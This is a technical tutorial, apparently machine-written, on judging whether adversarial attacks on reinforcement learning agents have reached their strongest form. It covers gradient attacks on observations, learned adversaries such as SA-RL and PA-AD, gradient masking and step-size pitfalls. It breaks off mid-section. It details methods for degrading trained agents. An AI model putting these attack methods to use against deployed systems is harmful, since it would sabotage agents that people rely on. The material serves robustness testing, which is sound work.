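# How to tell whether an adversarial attack has reached its limit when testing reinforcement learning agents

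## What an attacked return measures and when an attack is saturated

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error: the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and in most current systems the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game of Pong or a timed walk by a simulated robot. The return is the total reward of an episode. Theoretical work usually multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even over infinitely many steps. Test scores often omit the discount. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which showed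 early on that tiny changes to the screen can ruin a trained Atari agent's play, reports the undiscounted return averaged over ten episodes.

To test the robustness of a trained agent, called the victim, researchers freeze it, attack it, and report the return it still earns. That return depends on both the victim and the attack, so a high value can come from a robust victim or a weak attack.

### Two threat models

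A threat model states what the attacker may change. In an observation attack, an adversary h sits between the environment and the victim and replaces each true state s with a perturbed state h(s). The victim acts on h(s), but the world carries on from s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compare this to a noisy GPS sensor in a car: the reading is off, while the car is where it is. The perturbation budget ε limits the adversary at every step, usually coordinate by coordinate:

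‖h(s) − s‖∞ ≤ ε

Attackers also differ in the access they need. Some need the victim's network weights, while others only need to run the victim and observe its behavior. This access affects which harmful perturbations an attacker finds, but not which perturbations the budget allows.

An attacker can also control another player in the victim's environment. This attacker makes legal moves and changes what the victim sees only by changing their shared environment. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that plan with learned models of their environment, lists such opponents as an attack surface alongside perturbed observations. The rules of the game limit the attack instead of ε, and the score is often a win rate rather than a sum of rewards.

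The same definitions serve both cases. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let J(π, a) be the victim's average return under attack a, taken over every episode that could occur. This is the attacked return. The worst-case return and the attack gap are then

J_wc(π) = min over a in A of J(π, a)

gap(a) = J(π, a) − J_wc(π)

For observation attacks on a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues show that an adversary reaching this minimum exists. Finding it is another matter.

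### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The worst-case return J_wc is the minimum over A, so the true average return under any attack in A is an upper bound on it.

Suppose a developer claims that an agent keeps an average return of at least c under any allowed attack. A single allowed attack that brings the true average below c refutes the claim, but one that leaves it above c doesn't prove the claim, because another allowed attack may bring it below c.

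*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tests several attacks on several agents in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input along the gradient and clips it back into the budget, lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21.0 to −21.0. Under the same attack, RADIAL-DQN, an agent trained to keep its loss low under perturbation, still scored 21.0 at budgets of both 1/255 and 3/255. PA-AD, a learned adversary that picks a bad action for the victim and uses gradients to find a perturbation that induces it, lowered RADIAL-DQN's score to 13.2 at 3/255.

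On the undefended agent, PGD did slightly more damage than PA-AD, which left a return of −19.0 at the larger budget. PGD failed only against the defended agent, so an attack's success against one agent is not a good reason to trust it against another.

The bound holds only for the mean. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports the interquartile mean of the episode returns, which drops the top and bottom quarters. If a few episodes go unusually well, this figure lies below the ordinary mean and may not bound the worst-case return.

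### How this differs from testing an image classifier

Many of the methods for testing agents with adversarial attacks come from image classification, where the problem is simpler. The attacker perturbs one image, the classifier labels it, and the result does not affect the next image. If the classifier is deterministic, a perturbation that changes an image's label will change it every time.

As *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a perturbed observation changes the agent's action, the action changes the next state, and the damage compounds along the trajectory. The most harmful perturbation at a given moment may therefore cause no immediate loss of reward. The return is also random, since starting states, the environment's dynamics and sometimes the policy itself vary from run to run. A single bad episode under attack may be due to chance, so showing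 that the attack lowers the return requires averaging over many episodes.

### Four sources of error in a reported figure

A published attacked return is an average over a limited number of episodes. Its distance from the quantity of interest splits in two:

reported figure − J_wc(π) = [reported figure − J(π, a)] + gap(a)

The first bracket is sampling noise. The gap has three causes of its own, which gives four sources of error altogether.

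Imperfect optimisation at each step is the most familiar. Many observation attacks solve a small problem at every time step: within the ε-box around s, find the observation that most increases some measure of harm L. The cheapest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction of the gradient:

h(s) = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

This is the exact answer if L is linear in the observation. Neural networks are not linear, and Huang and colleagues chose the method knowing that it gives up some success for speed.

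Even with a perfect solver, an attack's strength depends on what the solver maximises. Many attacks target only the current step, for example by making the victim's preferred action as unlikely as possible. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PA-AD, describes such attacks as myopic, because the strongest adversary may steer the victim into a trap over many moves. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which this happens. The agent follows a flawless lookup-table policy, with no neural network to fool, and always reaches its goal when it isn't attacked. An adversary that plans ahead repeatedly sends the agent into a trap, even though it can only display a neighbouring cell in place of the true one.

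Adversaries trained on the victim's actual return avoid this short-sightedness, but they can fall short for a third reason, too little training or too narrow a search. Sun and colleagues distinguish an attack's optimal formulation, whose ideal solution is the worst case, from the solution that deep reinforcement learning finds with finite samples. The two can be far apart, as their Pong results show. SA-RL, the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, learns to output the perturbed observation directly and has an optimal formulation. Yet at a budget of 0.0002 it left an undefended agent with a score of 20, while PA-AD, with the same budget and number of training steps, drove the agent to −21. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) also found, in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, that the training settings that produce the strongest adversary for one victim often fail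 against another.

Finally, sampling noise depends on the number of episodes. Huang and colleagues used 10, the 2021 papers used 50 per attack on simulated robots, and the *Unified and Constrained View* evaluation used 1,000 per attacker.

Together, the first three errors can only make the victim look too robust, because they add up to the gap. Reducing just one of them may not lower the return, since solving a badly chosen objective more exactly may leave the return unchanged or even raise it. Noise can push the measured return up or down when the tester has fixed the attack beforehand. If the tester instead runs many attackers and publishes the lowest average, noise tends to push that average down, making the victim look more fragile than it is.

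### Saturation, and why a plateau is not enough

An attack is saturated when its gap is smaller than a margin δ that the tester stated in advance, so that more effort would not change the conclusion. The term means little unless the tester has also specified the threat model and the attack family.

The threat model determines the set A and therefore the worst-case return. An attack that is saturated at ε = 0.05 may be far from saturated at ε = 0.10, and a result about perturbed observations can't be used to draw conclusions about opponents.

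The attack family F is the kind of attack that the tester actually ran, such as PGD with one particular loss, or SA-RL adversaries with one network design. If J_F(π) is the lowest return that any member of the family could cause, the gap splits again:

gap(a) = [J(π, a) − J_F(π)] + [J_F(π) − J_wc(π)]

Extra gradient steps, longer training and more random restarts within the family can shrink the first bracket but not the second. Only a stronger attack from outside the family, or a certificate (a proved lower bound on the return), gives information about the second. Most evidence therefore supports only a claim of saturation within a family, and the choice of family can matter a great deal. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, a policy that Andam and colleagues trained with a constraint on its worst-case performance had a return of 3,108 under the best SA-RL attacker and 1,603 under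 the best PA-AD attacker. For a policy from an older method, SA-RL was the stronger attack, with a return of 401, compared with 591 under PA-AD.

The margin should depend on the decision the test informs. If an agent must keep a return of at least 2,500 and the best attack found leaves it with 2,900, the agent still passes if a stronger attack would lower the return by up to 400 more. A tester who can rule out a larger drop may stop.

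Testers usually see a plateau, where the attacked return stops falling as they add steps, training or configurations. Both saturated and stuck attacks produce a plateau. A stuck attacker may have settled in a local optimum or never explored the behaviour that does the damage. The victim's gradients may also be useless even though harmful perturbations exist, a condition known as gradient masking. Under PGD, RADIAL-DQN kept the same perfect score after the budget tripled, even though its score could fall by almost eight points at that budget.

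### One victim under eight conditions

One agent from 2021 shows how much the choice of attack can change how robust an agent appears. The agent is SA-PPO on Walker2d, with ε = 0.05. PPO is a standard training algorithm, and the SA variant adds a penalty that keeps the policy's actions similar across neighbouring observations. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, except the last, which Sun and colleagues added when they repeated the comparison.

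| Attack | How it chooses the perturbation | Average return ± standard deviation, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4,487 ± 61 |
| Critic | Follows the gradient of a network that estimates future reward | 4,875 ± 30 |
| Random | Adds uniform noise | 4,867 ± 39 |
| Snooping | Attacks an imitation of the victim and transfers the result | 3,928 ± 1,661 |
| Robust Sarsa | Learns a value function for the victim and steers it to low-value actions | 3,808 ± 138 |
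| Maximal action difference | Changes the victim's action as much as possible | 3,668 ± 1,789 |
| SA-RL | Trains an adversary on the victim's return | 2,908 ± 1,136 |
| PA-AD | Trains an adversary to choose target actions, then finds perturbations by gradient | 1,042 ± 153 |

A tester who used only random noise or only the critic attack would have concluded that perturbation does this agent no harm, since the agent scored higher under either one than with no attack. Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack in the same group's earlier work, lowered the score to 3,808, a loss of 15 per cent. That was the lowest result over 30 settings, which looks like a reasonable search. SA-RL raised the loss to 35 per cent, with Zhang and colleagues typically training 100 to 200 adversaries per victim. PA-AD, with the same budget, raised it to 77 per cent. Zhang and colleagues wrote that "the strongest adversary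 determines the true robustness of an agent". This is correct for the strongest adversary in the allowed set, but the strongest of a couple of hundred trained ones gives only an upper bound on the agent's robustness.

An agent required to keep a return of 2,500 would have passed on the SA-RL figure, but that pass would be valid only if the gap was below 408. The PA-AD result puts the gap at about 1,866 or more. That difference is too large to be noise, since over 50 episodes the standard error is about 160 for the SA-RL average and about 22 for the PA-AD average.

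The attacked return of 1,042 may not be the floor either. The implementation Sun and colleagues describe approximates the per-step problem with the one-step gradient sign method, and they note that PGD could improve on it. Their adversary also had finite training, so two of the three causes of a gap still applied to that result.

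## Adding gradient steps to attacks on each observation

At every time step, an attacker who perturbs observations must choose one point in the ε-box around the true state. Taking more gradient steps is the simplest way to look for a better point, and papers often cite a high step count as evidence of a strong attack. However, more gradient steps can reduce only one of the four errors, imperfect optimisation at each time step. They don't always reduce it, because step size and starting point matter as much as the number of steps.

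### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method comes from image classification, where the attacker raises the classifier's loss on the correct label. An agent's observations have no correct labels. Huang and colleagues therefore used the victim's own preferred action a* at the true state as the label, on the assumption that the victim plays well. Their attack moves the observation ŝ so that this action becomes less likely, which means raising the loss

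L(ŝ) = −log π(a* | ŝ)

Gradient-based attacks need an adjustment to work on deep Q-networks (DQN). A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the future reward the agent can expect after taking it, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to the input almost never alters that choice, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere. To compute the perturbation, Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into smoothly varying probabilities. During play, the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

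PGD repeats the sign step K times with a smaller step size η:

ŝ₀ = s

ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ + η · sign(∇L(ŝₖ)))

The clip moves any coordinate that has left the ε-box back to the box's edge. With K = 1 and η = ε, the attack is the fast gradient sign method. Many versions for image classifiers start from a random point in the box instead of from s. A tester can also restart the attack from several random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

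PGD takes several small steps instead of one large one and recomputes the gradient after each. This helps most when the box is large or the gradient changes sharply inside it. Sun and colleagues used a single step against undefended Atari agents but 30 steps against defended ones, because they found these much harder to attack.

### What the steps maximise

The loss above measures only whether the victim is likely to keep its preferred action. For robots with continuous actions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, an earlier paper from the group that introduced SA-RL, proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the victim's action distributions at s and at ŝ. If the policy draws its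 action from a normal distribution with mean μ and a fixed covariance Σ, this amounts to maximising

(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Neither objective contains the reward. The critic attack brings it in through a network Q that estimates the value of each action, and searches for the observation that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ))

The first argument stays at the true state, where the action takes effect. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier published version moved both arguments together and that the corrected version was more successful.

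PPO learns V(s), the value of being in a state, but not a Q function, so testers have attacked PPO agents by minimising V(ŝ). This finds an observation that looks like a bad state, but showing it to the agent may not trigger a bad action in the state it is really in. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is why the critic attack typically works poorly on PPO agents. It could also explain why the Walker2d agent in the previous section scored higher under the critic attack than under no attack.

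### Step size limits how far an attack can move

For their DQN attack, Zhang and colleagues start at the clean observation and give η = ε/K as the typical step size. The K steps can then move each coordinate by at most ε in total, so the observation stays inside the box without clipping.

This choice also limits the search. If the gradient's sign is positive on n₊ steps and negative on n₋ steps for some coordinate, that coordinate ends up at a distance of

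(ε/K) · (n₊ − n₋)

from where it started. With seven positive and three negative signs out of ten, it ends at 0.4ε. With 35 positive and 15 negative out of 50, it also ends at 0.4ε. A coordinate reaches the edge of the box only if every sign agrees, and an attack that starts off in the wrong direction can't make up the lost distance. Going from 10 steps to 50 traces the same sort of path more precisely, without letting the attack reach any farther.

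Sun and colleagues took 30 steps of size ε/10, so their attack could move up to 3ε in total, more than enough to cross the 2ε-wide box. Their attack can search more of the box than one that takes 50 steps of size ε/50, so a step count is of little use without the step size.

### A start from which the attack never moves

The MAD objective measures how far the victim's action distribution has moved from the clean one. At the clean observation this distance is zero, its minimum, and so the gradient there is zero too. The formula makes this plain, since the gradient is

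2 J(ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where J holds the derivatives of μ, and the last bracket vanishes at ŝ = s. An attack that starts there and follows the gradient alone stays there, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The loss based on the preferred action doesn't have this problem, because it compares the victim's probabilities with a fixed label.

A random start solves the problem, but Zhang and colleagues instead added random noise to each gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They used SGLD both for the MAD attack and for the penalty that trains SA agents, which requires the same maximisation.

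Andam and colleagues report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the code for this training penalty scaled the noise incorrectly. Training raises the budget gradually from zero, so the early steps are tiny. At that stage, the wrong scaling makes the method almost plain gradient ascent from a point where the gradient is zero. Most later codebases for robust agents build on this code, directly or through another codebase, and inherited the bug.

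The bug can't have disabled the penalty completely. On Walker2d at ε = 0.05, the SA-PPO agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with SGLD scored 2,468 under the strongest of their five attacks, while ordinary PPO scored 914. The bug's effect on published attack results is also unclear, since Andam and colleagues discuss it only for training. At test time the attack has its full budget from the start, so it is less likely to get stuck. Still, a tester who borrows an old MAD implementation should check that it changes the observation.

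Andam and colleagues also compared three ways to estimate the largest divergence in the box:

- SGLD with ten steps.
- One power iteration, which picks a random direction, measures the gradient a tiny distance along it, and then jumps the full budget in the direction of the gradient's signs. Because it measures the gradient slightly away from s, it avoids the zero.
- Convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds and computes limits that its outputs can't exceed anywhere in the box.

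They tracked all three estimates while training an agent with the relaxation. The relaxation gave a far higher value than SGLD, and the single power iteration gave a better estimate than ten SGLD steps.

Relaxation gives an upper bound on the divergence, so part of the large gap comes from the looseness of that bound and not from SGLD's failure to find the maximum. The bound also pushes each action coordinate to its own extreme, although there may be no single observation that produces all these extremes at once. The power iteration is more informative because it produces an actual observation in the box. If that observation has a larger divergence than the one SGLD found, SGLD missed the maximum by at least the difference. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' earlier judgement that ten steps are sufficient, although it concerns the training penalty and not the return under attack.

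### Solving each step better may not lower the return

Suppose an attack does find the largest divergence at every observation. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that connects this to the victim's value, its expected discounted return from a given state. For any starting state, the strongest observation attack can lower the value by at most

α · D, with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step. D is the largest total variation distance that a perturbation can cause in any state, which is the most it can change the probability of any set of actions.

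The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max, but no attack can lower the value by more than 200 times R_max, so the bound helps only if D is below about 0.01. For a DQN agent, which always takes its top action, D is either 0 or 1, so a single state in which the attacker can change the action makes the bound useless. D must also be the true maximum. Gradient steps find only a lower bound on D, so a small divergence found this way doesn't limit how far an attack could lower the value.

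The same paper gives the exact problem that the strongest attacker solves at each step:

min over ŝ in the box of the average of r + γ Ṽ(s′)

The average is over the actions the victim may take on seeing ŝ and the states s′ that may follow, r is the immediate reward, and Ṽ is the victim's value when the attack continues. A critic trained on the victim's ordinary play instead estimates the victim's value without an attack. An attack based on such a critic searches for the action that would hurt the victim most if the attack ended right afterwards, so it is myopic too.

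With discrete actions, extra gradient steps soon stop helping. Once the perturbed observation makes the victim choose a particular wrong action, increasing the loss further has no effect unless the victim switches to another action, which may be less harmful. Extra steps also don't solve the problem of which action to force and when. Sun and colleagues used the same 30-step solver for every attack on defended Atari agents, so any difference in strength between those attacks came from the choice of target, not the number of steps.

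*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, reports that an attack or a larger PGD budget sometimes raised the agent's reward, for example in the Atari game Freeway. The paper's explanation is that PGD is designed only to change the agent's actions, and the original actions may not have been the best available.

### Experiments that changed the number of steps

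Zhang and colleagues attacked four SA-DQN agents with both 10 and 50 PGD steps at ε = 1/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They had used convex relaxation to train these agents to keep the same top action under any allowed perturbation. The relaxation also gave a certification rate, the share of actions during play that they could prove no allowed perturbation would change.

| Game | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | Actions certified |
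|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 ± 10 | 1,232 ± 16 | 1,235 ± 17 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 ± 7,367 | 44,732 ± 8,060 | 44,678 ± 6,954 | 47.5% |

The figures are averages and standard deviations over 50 episodes. Zhang and colleagues correctly concluded that the additional steps did not reduce the rewards further, but in three of the four games they could hardly have done so. In Pong and Freeway, no attack could have changed any action in the certified episodes. In BankHeist, fewer than 2% of actions were open to change.

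Only RoadRunner really tests whether extra gradient steps help, and the test is weak. The standard error of the difference between the average scores under the 10-step and 50-step attacks is about 1,500 points, so 50 episodes could easily have missed a drop of 2,000. If the paper used its usual step size of ε/K, the 50-step attack also could move an observation no farther than the 10-step attack could.

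Other agents in the same paper would have made better test cases. Zhang and colleagues also trained SA-DQN with PGD in place of the relaxation, and ten attack steps partly lowered those agents' scores, from 33.9 to 23.7 in Freeway, from 1,245 to 1,006 in BankHeist, and from 34,032 to 20,402 in RoadRunner. None of these agents' actions had a certificate, so a better attack might have lowered the scores much further. The paper reports only 10-step results for them.

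*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* also tried 50 steps instead of 10, and found that the extra steps did not reduce robust agents' rewards any further. These rewards may not be the lowest possible, since a different attack may still do damage when PGD does not, as with RADIAL-DQN in the previous section.

Going from one step to 30 can make a very large difference. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) compares 30-step PGD with RI-FGSM, which takes one sign step from a random starting point. The table shows two of the agents attacked in the paper, RADIAL-DQN and the adversarially trained AT-DQN.

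| Victim | ε | One step, random start | 30-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 5/255 | 24,425 ± 939 | 7,195 ± 929 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 10/255 | 7,855 ± 637 | 495 ± 116 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 15/255 | 4,605 ± 582 | 0 ± 0 |
| AT-DQN, run 2 | 5/255 | 26,575 ± 2,622 | 15,585 ± 1,647 |
| AT-DQN, run 2 | 10/255 | 21,550 ± 2,148 | 2,360 ± 352 |
| AT-DQN, run 2 | 15/255 | 15,635 ± 1,072 | 0 ± 0 |

A tester who used only the single-step attack would have measured a score of 21,550 for the AT-DQN agent at 10/255, about nine times its score under PGD. The two attacks may also start from different points, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of step count, but the gaps are too large to ignore. These budgets are 5 to 15 times larger than those in the comparison of 10 and 50 steps. A straight-line approximation of the loss is more likely to fail over a larger box, so repeated steps have more error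 to correct.

Comparisons between step counts also need to use the same trained network. Three AT-DQN agents from the same training recipe scored 13,150, 20,160 and 375 under 30-step PGD at 5/255. A tester who used one step on the first agent and 30 on the third could mistake variation between training runs for an effect of the extra steps.

Comparisons between papers often mix step counts as well. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested its agents with four PGD steps, and Zhang and colleagues compared those scores with their own 10-step results. In RoadRunner, the older agent kept 48 per cent of its score and the PGD-trained SA-DQN kept 60 per cent. The mismatch probably favoured the older agent, which faced the weaker attack. If the newer agent had faced the weaker attack instead, its lead could have come from the difference in attacks alone.

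*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), which introduced an agent called CAR-DQN, compares attacks rather than step counts. It reports results at 1/255 under PGD and MinBest, an attack that makes the preferred action as unlikely as possible. An SA-DQN agent trained with PGD scored 966 under PGD and 1,118 under MinBest in BankHeist, so PGD was the stronger attack. MinBest was stronger in Freeway, where the same agent scored 23.4 under PGD and 21.1 under MinBest. CAR-DQN scored 33.7 under both attacks in Freeway, almost the same as its 34.0 without an attack. Two closely related attacks can therefore rank differently from game to game, and agreement between them is weak evidence that neither missed a more damaging perturbation.

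### When the gradient is no guide

Extra gradient steps don't help when gradients are masked. If the loss is flat around the observation, the steps have no direction to follow. If it is jagged, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. In both cases the attacked return levels off early, even though the box may contain a very harmful observation that the attack never approaches.

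The gradient in a critic attack is the product of two factors. One is how the critic's value changes with the action, and the other is how the victim's action changes with the observation. The gradient is useless if either factor is useless.

Zhang and colleagues found a case of a faulty critic on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task on which an ordinary agent gets the maximum score of 1,000. At ε = 0.3, the agent still scored 1,000 ± 0 over 50 episodes under random noise, the critic attack, MAD, and an attack that used a newly learned value function. When they trained this value function with an added penalty on abrupt changes in value between similar actions, which makes it the Robust Sarsa attack, the score fell to 92 ± 1, so the victim's own gradients had been usable throughout.

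The smoother critic did not always produce the stronger attack. Against ordinary PPO on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, the attack reduced the return to 716 without the penalty and 1,036 with it. Zhang and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and reported the most damaging result, so some of Robust Sarsa's advantage elsewhere may come from having more attempts.

Masking in the victim is harder to establish. The RADIAL paper found that an agent trained with A3C, another standard algorithm, withstood small PGD attacks at least as well as SA-DQN, without any robust training. The paper attributes this partly to a slightly different network architecture. The agent may really be more robust, or PGD may work badly on that network, and more steps of the same attack can't show which is true.

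Restarts help when the search gets stuck in one part of the box. A random start moves the attack away from a flat spot at the clean observation, and several starts reduce the risk that every run ends at the same poor maximum. Restarts don't help if the gradient is uninformative throughout the box. They also take a lot of computation, because the attacker must repeat the search at every time step. Ten restarts of 50 steps, over 50 episodes of 1,000 time steps each, require 25 million gradient computations.

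Restarting a one-step attack several times may not replace taking more steps either. The curriculum paper includes two variants of RI-FGSM labelled "multi", which presumably make several attempts per observation. At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 21,115 and 22,345 against these variants, not much below its 24,425 against plain RI-FGSM and far above its 7,195 against 30-step PGD.

A different loss can restore a gradient that the usual one has lost. The softmax that Huang and colleagues added for DQN agents is the simplest example. It has a weakness of its own, since a Q-value far above the rest gives its action a probability close to 1, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, so this does no harm until rounding turns it into an exact zero. The attacker can avoid the problem by working on the Q-values directly and maximising the margin

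max over a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

This margin doesn't flatten out when the victim is confident, and it becomes positive exactly when the victim changes its action. Zhang and colleagues use it in SA-DQN's training penalty.

In a gradient-free search, the attacker tries many perturbed observations, runs each through the victim, and keeps the one with the best value of the objective. Gradient masking doesn't affect this search, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of input coordinates grows. InvertedPendulum has four, so a grid of 21 values per coordinate needs 194,481 trials per time step, which is feasible. Walker2d has 17, and trying only the corners of the box of allowed perturbations already takes 131,072 trials. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 coordinates, so a search can sample only a tiny part of the box. In small environments, a near-exhaustive search can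 show directly how much the gradient steps missed, at least for the objective that both methods maximise.

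## Training an adversary with reinforcement learning

The per-step losses in the previous section do not measure the damage an attack does over a whole episode. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, as the victim's training did, to learn from the victim's return. The strength of the attack then depends on how well the attacker solves this learning problem.

### The attacker's own decision process

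A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues start from a lemma in their group's 2020 paper. If the victim's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, the victim and its environment together form a new MDP in which the attacker is the agent:

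- The state is the true state s.
- The action is the perturbed observation ŝ, chosen from the ε-box around s.
- The reward is −r, where r is the victim's reward.
- The next state follows p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).

The last line describes one step of play. The attacker shows the victim ŝ, the victim draws an action from π(· | ŝ), and the environment transitions from s. The attacker knows how likely each action is but not which one the victim will draw.

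Under mild conditions, every MDP has an optimal policy. In this MDP, that policy is an optimal adversary, which gives the victim the lowest possible value from every starting state. At least one optimal adversary is deterministic and memoryless, so it shows the same false observation whenever a true state recurs. The exact per-step problem in the previous section, with its value Ṽ under continued attack, is the Bellman equation of this MDP. The same reduction works in a game, where a fixed victim becomes part of its opponent's environment.

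The lemma concerns the discounted return, while most published scores are undiscounted. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one. An attacker that is optimal for the discounted return may therefore neglect the end of a 1,000-step episode, although rewards there count fully towards the score.

### The grid world, solved exactly

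The grid world from the first section is small enough to solve this MDP without a neural network. The agent earns +1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and −1 each time it runs into a trap, after which the game continues. The adversary earns the opposite rewards and may display any of the four cells next to the agent's true cell. Both use a discount factor of 0.9.

For each true cell, the attacker looks up the move that the agent's policy prescribes in each cell it could display, and works out where that move would lead from the true cell. Suppose the agent stands to the left of a trap and its policy says to go up and around. If the policy says "right" in the cell below, the attacker displays that cell and the agent walks into the trap. To plan ahead, the attacker repeats the update

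V̂(s) = max over ŝ of [−r + γ V̂(s′)]

until the values settle. A single trap is worth 1 to the attacker. A loop that brings the agent back to a trap every second move is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3, so it pays to allow several harmless moves first if they lead to such a loop. A myopic attacker has no reason to make them.

Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward under the optimal adversary as −∞. This must be the undiscounted total over an episode that never ends, since the discounted return can't fall below −10.

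Zhang and colleagues call this failure an intrinsic weakness of the policy, as distinct from the fragility of a neural network. Making a network smoother may not remove the weakness, because the right move can differ between neighbouring cells.

### SA-RL

A simulated robot has a continuous state, so the attacker can't list every case. SA-RL trains a neural network to approximate the optimal adversary:

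1. The adversary network receives the true state s and draws a perturbation Δ.
2. The attack clips s + Δ to the ε-box, which gives ŝ.
3. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
4. The attacker stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary, and the cycle starts again.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, but it must see the true state and the reward, change the victim's observations, and run the victim for a very large number of steps. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries for 2 million steps on three simulated robots and 5 million on a fourth.

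The adversary is hard to train because its network has to output a number for every coordinate of the observation, and at first these numbers are more or less random. Suppose that each of d coordinates can shift the victim's output by the same small amount. If all the shifts have the same sign, the total is d times that amount, but if the signs are random, it is typically only about √d times. Coordinated noise is therefore about 3 times as effective as random noise with 11 coordinates, 11 times with 111, and 168 times with the 28,224 pixels of four stacked Atari frames. An untrained SA-RL adversary can learn less from its own attempts as the observation gets larger.

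### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa trains a value function instead of an attacker. The tester lets the victim play without interference and records the state, action, reward, next state and next action at each step. The tester then trains a network Q to make Q(s, a) match r + γQ(s′, a′), with the smoothness penalty from the previous section. At test time, the attack takes gradient steps on the observation ŝ to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)).

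This attack needs gradients through the victim's policy, but not the victim's own value network. It takes much less compute than SA-RL because it learns a single value function, Q, from ordinary play and uses it for the whole test. But like other critics trained on ordinary play, Q does not account for later attacks.

Sun and colleagues use a small MDP with two branches to prove that such an attack can miss the strongest adversary. The following numbers satisfy their conditions. A victim first goes to branch A or branch B with equal probability, then picks the better of two actions there 90 per cent of the time. The two actions give rewards of 10 and −10 in A, and 6 and 4 in B. The attacker can shift any of these probabilities by 0.3.

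| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward without an attack | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Expected reward if the attack continues | 2.0 | 5.2 |

An attack based on ordinary values steers the victim towards B, which looks worse by those values, and leaves it with an average of 4.56. The best attack steers it towards A, where more damage is possible, and leaves it with 2.64. The MAD attack's objective gives no reason to prefer either direction, since moving the first probability from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the policy as much as moving it to 0.8.

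Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, measured how much this matters under a different threat model, in which the attacker adds a bounded perturbation δ to the victim's action. One of their attacks minimises the victim's ordinary Q-value. The other minimises a value Q_adv that assumes the attack will continue, which they learn from

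Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · average over s′ of [min over δ of the average of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)]

The second attack was stronger for all 32 reported combinations of training method and robot. On Ant, a four-legged robot, an ordinary PPO agent's reward fell from 2,964 to 540 under the first attack and to −114 under the second. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the difference was small, with a reward of 1,551 under the first attack and 1,473 under the second. These figures show that an attack using a critic trained on unattacked play can do much less damage than is possible, though they don't measure how far Robust Sarsa itself falls short.

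### PA-AD

PA-AD keeps the long-term planning of SA-RL but uses gradients to compute the detailed perturbation. Sun and colleagues call its two parts the director and the actor. The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning that takes the true state as input and outputs the desired change in the victim's behaviour. The actor, which isn't trained, uses the victim's gradients to find an observation that produces that change.

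If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director names a target action â, and the actor maximises

π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ)

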